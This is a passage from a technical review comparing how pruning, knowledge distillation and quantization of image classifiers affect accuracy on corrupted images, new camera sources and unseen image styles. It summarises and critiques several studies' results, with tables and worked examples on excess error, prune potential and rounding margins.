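Pruned networks still behaved much like the networks they came from. When Liebenwein and colleagues added random noise to test images, a pruned network agreed with its dense parent more often than a separately trained dense network did. They also reduced images to the 10% of pixels that most influenced the parent's prediction. The pruned networks could still classify these images confidently, while the separately trained network could not. Pruning therefore preserves much of how the parent reaches its answers, but the remaining differences are large enough to matter on noisy images.

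They then repeated the experiment with corrupted images mixed into training and retraining. The training corruptions included impulse noise, shot noise, two kinds of blur and snow. Gaussian noise, two other blurs, fog, frost and several more appeared only in the test. The average prune potential on unseen corruptions rose from 66.7% to 84.7% for ResNet20 and from 80.9% to 97.0% for VGG16, which was the same as VGG16's prune potential on the training mixture. The link between sparsity and the excess-error difference almost disappeared, except in small networks such as ResNet20.

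These gains had two limitations. Every unseen corruption belonged to a family that the training mixture also covered, such as noise or blur, so the test was easier than a truly unexpected shift. Filter pruning also did worse in some networks. Under one filter method, VGG16's prune potential was 85.4% on ordinary images after ordinary training, but 48.0% on the training mixture after training with corruptions. Liebenwein and colleagues advise engineers not to prune at all if unexpected shifts may occur, and to prune fully only if training can cover the shifts in advance.

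### Six ways to prune

Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, suspected that earlier researchers had blamed compression in general for the faults of particular pruning methods. They compared six methods at five sparsities from 50% to 95% on several convolutional networks, and trained five copies of each combination on CIFAR-10. They then tested the trained networks on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with 15 types of corruption.

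Two of the methods are traditional.

- Fine-tuning trains the network for 160 epochs (passes through the training data), deletes all the unwanted weights at once, and trains for another 40 epochs at the low learning rate that training ended with. The learning rate sets how large a change each training step makes.
- Gradual magnitude pruning deletes weights during a single training run. After k of n pruning steps, the sparsity is s[1 − (1 − k/n)³], where s is the target. With a target of 95% and 105 steps, the network is already 67% sparse after 35 steps. Most of the deletion happens early, and the rest of the run repairs the damage.

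Two more methods come from the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains a small subnetwork, the "winning ticket", that could have reached the same accuracy if trained alone from the same starting weights. Both methods train the network fully, delete the smallest 20% of the remaining weights, and repeat. Thirteen rounds leave 0.8¹³ of the weights, or 5.5%.

- Weight rewinding resets the surviving weights after each round to the values they had early in training, then trains them again.
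- Learning-rate rewinding keeps the trained values and restarts only the learning-rate schedule, so that each round begins with large steps again.

The last two, which prune at initialisation, never train the weights at all.

- Edgepopup starts from random weights and uses the training data to learn which of them to keep. All the learning consists of choosing connections.
- Biprop does the same and also reduces each weight to one of two values.

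In the experiments with edgepopup, Diffenderfer and colleagues started from weights that were already two-valued, so both methods produced networks with very small files.

### Pruned networks that gained accuracy on corrupted images

The table gives results for ResNet-18 at 95% sparsity, a compression ratio of 20 by number of weights. The networks were trained only on ordinary images. A negative excess-error difference means the pruned network had a smaller out-of-domain gap than the dense one.

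| Method | Ordinary images | Corrupted images | Excess-error difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 95.1% | 73.7% | – |
| Fine-tuning | 93.4% | 68.0% | +4.0 |
| Gradual magnitude pruning | 93.9% | 73.0% | −0.5 |
| Weight rewinding | 95.1% | 74.3% | −0.6 |
| Learning-rate rewinding | 95.7% | 75.6% | −1.3 |
| Edgepopup | 92.7% | 73.4% | −2.1 |
| Biprop | 92.1% | 73.4% | −2.7 |

Fine-tuning clearly did more harm on corrupted images, lowering accuracy by 5.7 points on them and 1.7 on ordinary ones. Diffenderfer and colleagues group gradual pruning with fine-tuning because both methods tended to lower accuracy on corrupted images across their networks. For this network, however, gradual pruning lowered accuracy only slightly, and by less on corrupted images than on ordinary ones.

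Learning-rate rewinding beat the dense network on both test sets. Edgepopup and biprop lost two to three points of accuracy on ordinary images and almost nothing on corrupted ones. At 90% sparsity, edgepopup did better, with 94.1% accuracy on ordinary images and 76.0% on corrupted ones. Versions of edgepopup with full-precision weights also gained robustness in some settings, so rounding the weights to two values isn't the only cause of the gains.

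The comparison with the dense network isn't entirely fair. Thirteen rounds of rewinding take about 2,080 epochs, compared with 160 for the dense network and 200 for fine-tuning. The rewound networks also used a slightly different version of ResNet-18 from all the others.

Diffenderfer and colleagues compared the two training methods by turning fine-tuning into learning-rate rewinding one change at a time, always ending at 95% sparsity. Retraining for longer after a single pruning step gave 70.9% accuracy on corrupted images. Restarting the learning-rate schedule raised this to 72.6%, still below the dense network's 73.7%, and pruning over four or more rounds raised it to at least 75%. Pruning in rounds mattered more than retraining for longer, but each round also adds a full training run. Because the experiment didn't include a dense network trained for as many epochs, it is unclear how much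 of the gain came from gradual pruning and how much from repeated training.

Networks that were larger before pruning gained more, especially from pruning at initialisation. The next table gives accuracy on corrupted images for four networks, again at 95% sparsity and trained without corrupted images.

| Network | Weights before pruning | Dense | Learning-rate rewinding | Edgepopup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
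| ResNeXt-29 | 4.8 million | 71.2% | 72.1% | 69.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | 73.7% | 75.6% | 73.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 74.4% | 75.7% | 76.6% |
| WideResNet-18 | 44.7 million | 74.6% | 77.1% | 75.9% |

Edgepopup lowered the smallest network's accuracy by 2.2 points and raised the accuracy of the two largest. This makes sense because edgepopup can only choose among random weights, and a large network offers many more combinations.

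The table also includes a small network trained directly, the dense ResNeXt-29. After rewinding, WideResNet-18 has 2.2 million weights, less than half as many as ResNeXt-29, but scores 5.9 points higher on corrupted images. The two score almost the same on ordinary images, at 95.8% and 95.4%. Their architectures differ, so this isn't a proper same-size control, but it suggests that starting large and pruning can produce a more robust network than starting small.

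Changing the training images had a much larger effect than any pruning method. AugMix trains a network on random mixtures of altered images, leaving out alterations that overlap with the test corruptions. It raised the dense ResNet-18's accuracy on corrupted images from 73.7% to 89.2%. With AugMix, learning-rate rewinding at 95% sparsity reached 89.6%, so its advantage over the dense network shrank to 0.4 points. Fine-tuning still did extra harm, with an excess-error difference of 2.1 points.

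Pruning also saves enough memory to combine several models. Six WideResNet-18 networks at 95% sparsity take up 30% of the memory of one dense network. Diffenderfer and colleagues trained half of them with AugMix and half with added Gaussian noise, and for each batch of test images they used the half whose training images had the more similar spectrum. Together, the six networks scored 92.75% on corrupted images, compared with 89.3% for a single dense network trained with AugMix. Dense networks could be combined in the same way, but they would need more memory.

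### What the existence theorem leaves open

Diffenderfer and colleagues also give a theorem in support of robust compressed networks. Take a dense network with ℓ layers of width w that is already accurate and robust. A random two-valued network with 2ℓ layers and a width of the order of

ℓw^(3/2)/ε + ℓw · log(ℓw/δ)

contains, with probability 1 − δ, a subnetwork whose outputs differ from the dense network's by at most ε. If ε is small, the subnetwork gives nearly the same answers as the dense network on corrupted images too.

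The theorem requires a random network far larger than the dense one. For a dense network with 10 layers of width 100, an error ε of 0.1 and δ of 5%, the formula gives a width of about 110,000, ignoring constant factors. The experiments looked for subnetworks inside the dense architecture itself, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

The theorem also doesn't show that edgepopup, biprop or any other practical method would find the subnetwork. And because the subnetwork approximates the dense network, the theorem could at best explain equal robustness. It doesn't explain why some pruned networks do better than dense ones, which was the surprising result of the experiments. Diffenderfer and colleagues list the cause as an open question.

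### Sorting corruptions by frequency

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues looked for an explanation in the corruptions using Fourier analysis, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the image and carry features like overall brightness, while high-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next. To classify a corruption, the researchers subtracted each original CIFAR-10 image from its corrupted version and measured how the difference was distributed over the frequencies.

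| Frequency of the change | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Low | brightness, contrast, fog, frost, snow |
| Middle | blurs, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |
| High | Gaussian, impulse and shot noise |

They also classified CIFAR-10.1, the set of newly collected photographs. It has no matching originals to subtract, so they compared the average spectrum of each class in the two collections. The change was mostly low-frequency.

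For pruned networks, the line relating in-domain to out-of-domain accuracy usually fitted well for low-frequency changes, including the new photographs, but it often fitted poorly for middle- and high-frequency changes, such as pixelation and noise.

The ResNet-50 results in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* show nearly the same split by frequency. The pruned networks did much worse than a general loss of skill would predict on the three high-frequency corruptions, which are all types of noise. A general loss of skill is enough to explain the results on the other nine, which are low- or middle-frequency. The agreement is more convincing because the two studies used different data sets, networks and sparsities. The results for middle-frequency corruptions are less clear, because some of the CIFAR-10 networks departed from the line on them, while the pruned ResNet-50 suffered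 little extra harm.

Diffenderfer and colleagues tested sensitivity to frequency more directly by adding one wave pattern at a time to every test image and recording the error for each possible pattern. They used Conv8, a small convolutional network, at 80% sparsity. Pruning at initialisation lowered the error across nearly the whole range of frequencies, by up to 50 points for some patterns. The two traditional methods raised it for many patterns, by 10 points in some cases. The benefit of pruning at initialisation was largest for Conv8, and the gains for ResNet-18 were only a few points.

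Training on noise can make a network more robust to corruptions at some frequencies and less robust to those at others. Compared with ordinary training, training with Gaussian noise raised the dense ResNet-18's accuracy on images with such noise from 46.5% to 91.3%, but lowered it from 78.2% to 70.6% on images with altered contrast and from 88.2% to 81.9% on images with fog. An average over all corruptions can therefore obscure losses on some of them, and it depends most on whichever frequencies are most common in the benchmark.

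The Fourier account describes where pruned networks depart from the line better than it explains why. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues tested several properties of the networks that might predict robustness. One was how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the input. Others relied on Fourier analysis, which splits an image into amplitudes (how strong each wave is) and phases (where its crests lie). The phases hold most of the information about shapes, so objects stay recognisable when the amplitudes change. They changed an image's amplitudes step by step towards those of another image and recorded how soon the network changed its answer.

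For networks pruned at initialisation, these measures sometimes predicted accuracy on shifted images, but they failed for most high-frequency corruptions, where an explanation is most needed. No single property, including accuracy on ordinary images, predicted accuracy under every shift.

### Why the results differ

The pruning method explains part of the disagreement. Diffenderfer and colleagues found that deleting most of the weights at once and retraining briefly at a low learning rate clearly hurt performance on corrupted images more than on clean ones, while repeated pruning with full retraining did no such extra harm to the same network. But Liebenwein and colleagues also pruned in rounds and restarted the learning-rate schedule each time, and their ResNet20 still became more fragile. Their method was essentially learning-rate rewinding, which did best for ResNet-18.

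ResNet20 is a much smaller network than ResNet-18, so it had less capacity to spare. Several other results fit the idea that pruning does extra harm once it uses up the capacity that a task needs:

- In Liebenwein and colleagues' experiments, the wide WRN16-8 kept almost all its prune potential on corrupted images.
- Edgepopup helped the large networks and hurt the smallest.
- Gradual pruning to about 90% or 95% sparsity did no extra harm to ResNet-18 on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, but it did to ResNet-50 on the thousand classes of ImageNet.
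- ResNet18 lost a large part of its prune potential under corruption when its task was ImageNet.

Whether a network has spare capacity depends on the difficulty of the task, so the same architecture can have plenty on CIFAR-10 and little on ImageNet. The evidence for this is mostly indirect, because the two datasets also differ in image size and amount of training data, and the two research groups used different corruption strengths. Diffenderfer and colleagues ran the most direct test by comparing networks of different starting sizes with the same data and procedure, but those networks differed in architecture as well as number of weights.

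The effect of pruning depends as much on the kind of corruption as on the network. Pruning did the clearest extra harm on noisy images in ResNet-50 and ResNet20, so a benchmark with a larger share of noisy images will make pruning look worse. The natural shift in these studies, from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, behaved like the low-frequency corruptions, and accuracy on ordinary images predicted accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 well. Pruning is a greater concern with a camera that produces grainy pictures in poor light than with one whose pictures vary mainly in brightness.

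The four studies show that heavy pruning sometimes does extra harm on noisy images, but none included a proper control network of the same size, so they can't show whether small size alone is the cause. All the pruned networks were convolutional, so the results may not carry over to transformer-based image classifiers.

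## Experiments: pruning, distillation and quantization compared on a new image domain

Networks in use often receive pictures from another camera or place. Unlike corrupted copies of a photograph, these pictures show different scenes. In *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices*, Lulan Shen and colleagues at McGill University compared pruning, distillation and quantization on such pictures. They conclude that accuracy on a new image source falls as the compression ratio rises.

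The experiments used ResNets of five depths, from ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights to ResNet-152 with 58.2 million. Each network started with weights trained on ImageNet and was then fine-tuned on one of the three sources in Office-31, a set of 4,110 images of 31 kinds of office object: about 2,800 product pictures from Amazon, 795 webcam photographs and 498 from a good digital camera. Training used 90% of the chosen source. In-domain accuracy was measured on the other 10%, and out-of-domain accuracy on all the images in the other two sources. The figures below are averages over the three training sources and the six pairings of training and test source, unless the text names a particular source or pairing.

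### Pruned networks

Shen and colleagues used Li and colleagues' method of deleting the filters with the smallest weights, then retrained each pruned network for 100 epochs on its training source. The table shows the change in accuracy from the original dense network, in percentage points, ordered by compression ratio.

| Parent | Weights before and after (millions) | Compression ratio | In-domain change | Out-of-domain change |
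|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.6 → 21.3 | 1.1 | +0.7 | −0.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 58.2 → 42.6 | 1.4 | +1.5 | −1.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 42.6 → 23.6 | 1.8 | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| ResNet-34 | 21.3 → 11.2 | 1.9 | −1.8 | −9.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.6 → 11.2 | 2.1 | −3.3 | −14.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 58.2 → 23.6 | 2.5 | +0.7 | −9.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 → 4.5 | 2.5 | −2.8 | −2.5 |
| ResNet-101 | 42.6 → 11.2 | 3.8 | −2.7 | −20.4 |
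| ResNet-34 | 21.3 → 4.5 | 4.7 | −13.7 | −42.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 58.2 → 11.2 | 5.2 | −2.3 | −36.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.6 → 4.5 | 5.2 | −12.4 | −51.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 42.6 → 4.5 | 9.4 | −15.2 | −47.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 58.2 → 4.5 | 12.9 | −12.9 | −58.5 |

Eleven of the 13 pruned networks lost more accuracy out of domain than in domain. When ResNet-50 was pruned to 11.2 million weights, its accuracy fell from 92.6% to 89.3% in domain and from 76.6% to 61.8% out of domain, an excess-error difference of 11.5 points. The harm was also larger out of domain on the other scales. The error rate rose by a factor of 1.6 out of domain and 1.5 in domain, and the probit fell by 0.43 and 0.21, respectively. ResNet-152, pruned to the same size, lost 2.3 points in domain, which many engineers would accept, but 36.8 points out of domain.

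The dense ResNet-18 also has 11.2 million weights, so it serves as a same-size control, which the studies of corrupted images lacked. The four networks pruned to that size scored within two points of it in domain, but out of domain they scored between 41.8% and 62.7%, compared with 68.8% for the dense ResNet-18. Small size alone therefore doesn't explain the pruned networks' losses on the new sources.

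The in-domain figures rest on very few images. Going by the reported percentages, the held-out tenth contains 281 images from Amazon, 79 from the webcam and 49 from the digital camera. ResNet-50's in-domain loss of 3.3 points amounts to 11 images (six from Amazon, three from the webcam and two from the digital camera). Shen and colleagues used a single random split and chose the settings and the best dense networks on these same images, so the in-domain accuracies are probably a little high. Even so, sampling error can't explain the result. If the two networks' mistakes are treated as independent, the 95% margin around the in-domain loss is about ±4.6 points, and the top of that range, 7.9 points, is still far below the out-of-domain loss of 14.9 points.

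Differences between training runs are a more serious worry. The dense ResNet-101 trained on the digital-camera photographs scored 24.4% on the Amazon pictures, while the other four dense networks scored between 47% and 64%. After pruning to 23.6 million weights, it scored 55.8%. Because of that one bad run, the third row of the table shows an average out-of-domain loss of only 0.4 points. Leaving out this network's dense and pruned pair raises the average loss to 6.7 points.

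The average over six pairings also combines very different shifts. The webcam and digital-camera photographs resemble each other, and a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on webcam photographs scored 89.9% on held-out webcam photographs but 99.0% on digital-camera photographs. Pruning this model to 11.2 million weights lowered its score by 5.4 points on the digital-camera photographs and by 22.9 points on the Amazon pictures. The average therefore understates the harm under a large shift.

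### Large parents, heavy pruning and lost pretraining

Shen and colleagues also found that pruning a small network to a given size works better than pruning a large one to the same size. At 4.5 million weights, the network pruned from ResNet-18 scored 66.2% out of domain and the one pruned from ResNet-152 scored 20.1%. Starting from a small network is therefore sound advice for reaching a given size, but the result doesn't show that large networks are more fragile, because ResNet-152 has to lose 92% of its weights to reach 4.5 million and ResNet-18 only 60%.

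At equal compression ratios, the size of the parent network had no consistent effect on how many points were lost out of domain. At a ratio of 2.5, ResNet-152 lost 9.3 points and the smaller ResNet-18 lost 2.5. At 5.2, ResNet-152 lost 36.8 points and the smaller ResNet-50 lost 51.4. The loss was much more closely related to the compression ratio than to the size of the parent.

The learning rate during retraining also varied with the parent. It was fixed at 0.0001 for ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, while for the other three it started at 0.001 and dropped to 0.0001 after 70 epochs. This difference doesn't explain the ranking, because even among parents with the same schedule, larger ones gave worse networks of the same size. At 4.5 million weights, the networks made from ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-101 scored 66.2%, 29.9% and 24.1%, and those made from ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 scored 25.2%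 and 20.1%.

The starting weights for retraining matter more. Shen and colleagues write that the compressed networks "are then re-trained from scratch" on the training source. Taken literally, this means the remaining filters were reset to random values and lost everything they had learned from ImageNet's million-odd photographs. Elsewhere they say only that the pruned network is trained again.

The lightly pruned networks must have kept the trained values of their remaining weights. A ResNet-50 pruned to 21.3 million weights and retrained on about 450 digital-camera photographs (about 14 per kind of object) scored 59.5% on the Amazon pictures, close to the unpruned network's 61.0%. A network trained from random values would be very unlikely to score that high.

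The distinction matters less for the heavily pruned networks. Deleting 80% or 90% of a network at once leaves little of what it learned from ImageNet intact, and the network is then retrained on only a few hundred to a few thousand images from one source. This can restore accuracy on that source without restoring the general visual features that helped on the others. The dense ResNet-18 learned those features at its final size. The extra loss in these experiments may therefore come largely from damage to the ImageNet training that the new data couldn't repair. Retraining the pruned networks on ImageNet before the office images would test this.

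### Distilled networks

For distillation, Shen and colleagues used the fine-tuned dense networks as teachers. The students were smaller ResNets that started from their own ImageNet weights.

| Network | In-domain accuracy | Out-of-domain accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (teacher) | 92.6% | 76.6% |
| ResNet-18 taught by ResNet-50 | 93.2% | 68.6% |
| ResNet-18 trained directly | 91.0% | 68.8% |
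| ResNet-50 pruned to the size of ResNet-18 | 89.3% | 61.8% |

The student scores 0.5 points higher than its teacher in domain but 8.1 points lower out of domain. The directly trained ResNet-18 does just as badly out of domain, so the loss comes with the smaller network rather than with distillation. Compared with direct training, distillation added 2.1 points in domain and none out of domain.

Teachers that did better on new sources didn't produce students that did better on them. ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 scored 72.3%, 76.6% and 78.6% out of domain, and their ResNet-18 students scored 70.3%, 68.6% and 69.1%. Distillation was still a much better way to get a network with 11.2 million weights than pruning, as Shen and colleagues conclude. Under their training conditions, fine-tuning a small pretrained network was also much better than pruning.

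Distillation did more for unfamiliar images in a larger experiment by Berezovskiy and Morozov (2023), in *Weight Averaging Improves Knowledge Distillation under Domain Shift*. They trained on three styles of image and tested on a fourth, using PACS and OfficeHome, which has 65 kinds of household object in four styles. They repeated everything with three random seeds. With the same weight-averaging method for every network, the out-of-domain accuracies were:

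| Network | PACS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (teacher) | 89.4% | 73.0% |
| ResNet-18 taught by ResNet-50 | 86.7% | 66.6% |
| ResNet-18 trained directly | 83.0% | 61.9% |

The student closed more than half of the gap between the directly trained ResNet-18 and the teacher on PACS, and a little under half on OfficeHome. Part of the gain could come from longer training, because the students trained for 50,000 steps and the directly trained networks for 5,000. Berezovskiy and Morozov don't report in-domain accuracy, so readers can't calculate an excess-error difference from their results.

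Some evidence suggests that a student copies its teacher's behaviour on images that neither has seen. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022) found that distillation made a student's answers match its teacher's more often on unseen domains, counting wrong answers as well as right ones. The benefit of distillation depends on the type of shift. *ShiftKD* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compared more than 30 distillation methods on five data sets, with changes of style and with misleading cues that reverse at test time. Few methods worked against every shift, and Hinton and colleagues' original method was sometimes enough. The teacher's probabilities for wrong answers helped much less once the data shifted.

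### Quantized networks

Shen and colleagues rounded the weights and activations of the Amazon-trained networks to 8 bits, a compression ratio of about 4. They calibrated the rounding on the training images and did no retraining. Averaged over the five ResNets, accuracy fell by 1.5 points on Amazon pictures and 1.2 points on the other two sources. The excess-error difference is −0.3 points, so rounding did no extra harm to unfamiliar images. Pruning ResNet-50 by a factor of only 2.1 lowered its accuracy on the same two sources by 13 points.

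Quantization also compares well with a control that has a similar memory budget. The 8-bit ResNet-50 takes 23 megabytes and averages 72.1% accuracy on the two new sources. The control, a 32-bit ResNet-18, takes 43 megabytes and averages 65.3%, although it is 1.4 points more accurate on the Amazon pictures. An engineer with room for 43 megabytes would get better accuracy on unfamiliar images from a large network stored at 8 bits than from a small one stored at 32 bits.

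These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The results include two sets of figures for the dense ResNet-50 trained on Amazon pictures. Both give an in-domain accuracy of 90.04%, but accuracy on webcam photographs is 68.9% in one and 72.5% in the other. A loss of one or two points from rounding is believable only because the rounded network is made from the trained one, so both share a training run. The experiment also covers only one training source and one precision, and Shen and colleagues call for tests at 4 and 2 bits.

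### Pruning with several training styles

A network that learns from several image styles might keep filters that work for all of them. In *Toward domain generalized pruning by scoring out-of-distribution importance*, Cai, Li and Kot examined this on PACS, training on three styles and testing on the fourth. They estimated how much the training loss would rise without each filter, removed the least important filters in steps, and retrained on the same three styles. The table gives changes from the unpruned network in percentage points, averaged over the four choices of test style and five random seeds.

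| Network | Filters kept | In-domain change | Out-of-domain change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50% | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 30% | −3.4 | −7.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 50% | +2.3 | −2.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 30% | −0.3 | −7.8 |

Accuracy fell by more percentage points on unfamiliar styles than on familiar ones in every row. On the probit scale, however, ResNet-18 with 30% of its filters lost more on familiar styles. Its in-domain accuracy fell from 99.2% to 95.8%, a drop of 0.67 probits, while its out-of-domain accuracy fell from 81.6% to 74.3%, a drop of 0.25 probits. ResNet-50 with 30% of its filters lost more on unfamiliar styles on both scales.

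With half its filters removed, ResNet-50 became better at familiar styles and worse at unfamiliar ones. The gain on familiar styles is more likely to have come from the extra training than from the missing filters, as in the tissue-slide results of Teney and colleagues, but the experiment had no dense ResNet-50 with the same extra training to check this.

Cai, Li and Kot then pruned networks trained with two methods meant to improve accuracy on unseen styles, CORAL and Mixup. CORAL makes a network's internal features look alike across the training styles, and Mixup trains on blends of two images. With half the filters removed, accuracy on the unseen style fell by an average of 6.1 points for CORAL and 6.2 for Mixup, compared with 2.1 for ordinary training, and both ended up less accurate on that style than the ordinary network. On the training styles they lost at most 0.8 points. Cai, Li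 and Kot suspect the cause is the retraining, which used the ordinary training loss and may have undone the gains from CORAL and Mixup. The networks in the Office-31 experiments probably lost their ImageNet features in a similar way.

They also tried a filter ranking that protects filters whose removal would make the loss more uneven across the training styles. This ranking gave higher out-of-domain accuracy than the standard one in 13 of 16 comparisons. The largest gain was 4.6 points, for ResNet-50 with 30% of its filters when photographs were the unseen style.

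### Pruning that raises accuracy on new domains

If some filters respond mainly to quirks of the training domain, deleting them should improve accuracy on other domains. Sun (2023), in *Pruning for Better Domain Generalizability*, ranked each channel (the output of one filter) by how similar its average activation is on images from two domains, deleted the least similar ones, and fine-tuned the rest. A small network trained on plain MNIST digits scored 59.3% on MNIST-M, which shows the same digits over patches of colour photographs. Deleting 40% of the channels raised this to 61.1% before fine-tuning and 63.2% after. Deleting the most similar channels instead lowered it to 55.9% before fine-tuning and 58.4% after. Deleting the least similar 60% raised accuracy by more than five points over the unpruned network. Ordinary pruning by weight size also gave a small improvement.

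In the digit experiment, though, the ranking used MNIST-M images, so the method already had data from the new domain, although it did not need the labels. Sun does not report accuracy on the plain digits, so the accuracy loss on familiar images is unknown.

A fairer test used only the training styles to rank the channels. It started from MIRO, a training method that keeps a network's features close to those of a strong pretrained model. Removing 10% of the channels raised out-of-domain accuracy from 85.4% to 86.5% on PACS and from 70.5% to 71.4% on OfficeHome. Gains this small are hard to distinguish from differences between training runs. In *Domain-Aware Pruning*, Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini (2026) trained unpruned networks with MIRO and got 87.8% on PACS and 71.7% on OfficeHome, higher than the pruned networks in Sun's experiment.

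Sazdar and colleagues ran the broadest test of the idea, on five data sets from DomainBed, a benchmark that leaves out one image domain at a time and trains on the rest. Their method never changes the weights of a trained ResNet-50. It learns only which ones to keep, and favours those on which the training domains agree. For each weight it checks whether each domain's loss would fall if the weight went up or if it went down. The sensitivity score of a weight is

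S = −(average over all pairs of domains of sign(g_m) · sign(g_n)),

where g_m is the gradient of domain m's loss for that weight. With three training domains, S is −1 if all three pull the same way and +1/3 if one pulls against the other two. Each weight also has a learned number λ, and the network keeps the weight if λ − αS is above zero, where α sets the influence of the domains and S is a running average. The table gives out-of-domain accuracy, averaged over three seeds.

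| Data set | Dense | 40% sparsity (ratio 1.7) | 80% sparsity (ratio 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.7% | 87.8% | 86.0% |
| VLCS (four photo collections) | 77.4% | 76.8% | 72.8% |
| OfficeHome | 67.7% | 69.9% | 62.3% |
| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras) | 54.2% | 51.1% | 46.4% |
| DomainNet | 43.6% | 43.9% | 43.5% |
| Average | 65.7% | 65.9% | 62.2% |

At 40% sparsity, pruning clearly improved accuracy on two data sets and reduced it on TerraIncognita, where each domain is a different camera location, so average accuracy hardly changed. At 80% sparsity, the pruned networks kept 95% of the dense networks' accuracy on average, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as more than 98%.

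The gains at moderate sparsity probably have little to do with agreement between domains. Setting α to zero, which removes the sensitivity score, made almost no difference until few weights remained. Choosing which weights to keep is also a form of training on the source images, which the dense network did not receive. Some of the networks were also weak before pruning. Pruning a CORAL network raised its OfficeHome accuracy from 65.4% to 68.7%, but the published figure for dense CORAL is 68.6%.

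Sazdar and colleagues also report in-domain accuracy at 80% sparsity for two data sets. On PACS, in-domain accuracy rose by 0.2 points and out-of-domain accuracy by 0.8. On OfficeHome, they fell by 3.7 and 5.1 points, or 0.13 and 0.14 probits, so a general loss of accuracy accounts for nearly all the harm on unfamiliar styles. In the Office-31 experiments, ResNet-50 lost 51.4 points out of domain at nearly the same compression ratio. The data sets differ, and Sazdar and colleagues deleted single weights while Shen and colleagues deleted whole filters. But the contrast fits the explanation that retraining on a small, narrow source causes much of the harm, because the OfficeHome networks kept their remaining weights unchanged.

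## Experiments: quantization under distribution shift

The 8-bit ResNets in the Office-31 experiment lost no more accuracy on new image sources than on the source they had trained on. Later studies rounded more coarsely and tested transformers, robot models and models that combine images with text. Most found extra harm on at least some unfamiliar inputs, but a few found gains. A rule about score margins explains why the harm should depend on the number of bits and the difficulty of the input.

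### When rounding can change an answer

A classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest. Rounding the weights moves every score a little. Let ε be the largest amount by which any score moves on a given input. The highest score can fall by at most ε and any other can rise by at most ε, so the answer can change only if the margin, the gap between the two highest scores, is below 2ε.

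Suppose that rounding to 4 bits gives ε = 0.5, so the threshold is 1. Here are invented margins for ten familiar and ten unfamiliar inputs:

- Familiar: 0.4, 1.3, 2.1, 2.8, 3.5, 4.0, 4.6, 5.2, 6.1, 7.0
- Unfamiliar: 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2, 1.7, 2.2, 2.9, 3.6, 4.5

One familiar answer and four unfamiliar answers are at risk, although rounding disturbs the scores equally in both groups. The number at risk depends on the bit-width. A grid with b bits has 2^b − 1 steps, so its step is 17 times smaller at 8 bits than at 4, and 2.14 times larger at 3 bits. If ε grows in proportion to the step, the counts are:

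| Bits | Threshold 2ε | Familiar answers at risk | Unfamiliar answers at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.14 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 7 | 10 |

These counts are upper limits. If rounding raises both leading scores by the same amount, their order stays the same. A changed answer can also correct a mistake. If the network was already wrong on two of the four unfamiliar inputs at risk, 4-bit rounding could turn at most two correct answers into mistakes.

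The example also assumes that unfamiliar inputs have smaller margins, which is plausible but not guaranteed, because networks can be confidently wrong. Even where this is true, familiar inputs with equally small margins are just as vulnerable to rounding. The rule therefore predicts that accuracy will fall by more percentage points on any harder data, much as it would under a uniform loss of skill. Rounding would hurt unfamiliar inputs in particular if ε were larger on them, for instance because their activations fell outside the quantizer's range.

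### Measured margins

Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues (2026), in *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It*, measured margins and rounding errors. They compared classification with retrieval, in which a model ranks stored images or documents by their similarity to a query. Training pushes a classifier's correct class above every other class, but it pushes a retrieval model's correct document above only a sample of the others, so close rivals remain. The table shows how often 4-bit rounding of the weights changed the top answer.

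| Model | Classification | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (images) | 6.2% | 45.5% |
| ViT-L/16 (images) | 2.9% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B (text), same weights for both tasks | 8.6% | 41.2% |

To explain the difference, they divided each input's margin by 2ε. They found ε by running the original and the rounded model on the same input. A ratio of at least 1 means that rounding won't change the answer. The ratio reached 1 for 85.8% of classification inputs and 3.5% of retrieval queries, with medians of 5.73 and 0.081. Across 2,118 combinations of model, task and quantizer, the median ratio had a rank correlation of −0.88 with the share of changed answers. The correlation was −0.58 for the margin alone and +0.05 for ε alone.

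This is strong evidence for the mechanism, but it compares two tasks rather than testing a change of domain, so it doesn't show that photographs from a new source have smaller margins than familiar ones.

The study also shows that many of a model's results can change even when its accuracy score barely changes. After 4-bit rounding, CLIP ViT-L/14, a model that matches images with text, lost only 1.3% of its score for finding the right image, but 24.6% of its top results changed. Almost as many queries gained their correct image as lost it.

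Margins can also help restore a classifier's accuracy. Zhou and colleagues sent the quarter of inputs with the smallest margins to the original model and recovered 85% to 93% of the accuracy lost to rounding. This method needs no labels, so it could work on unfamiliar inputs too. They also offer a calibrated margin test that limits how often a changed answer goes undetected, but its guarantee holds only if the calibration inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in use, and they warn that it will degrade under a shift.

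### Image classifiers at 4 bits and below

*Recti-Q* calls the extra loss on shifted data the "Quantization-Induced Robustness Gap". It tests ResNet-50 and three sizes of DeiT, a transformer-based image classifier, with weights rounded to 4 bits, activations left at full precision, and no calibration data. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, no model lost more than 0.9 points.

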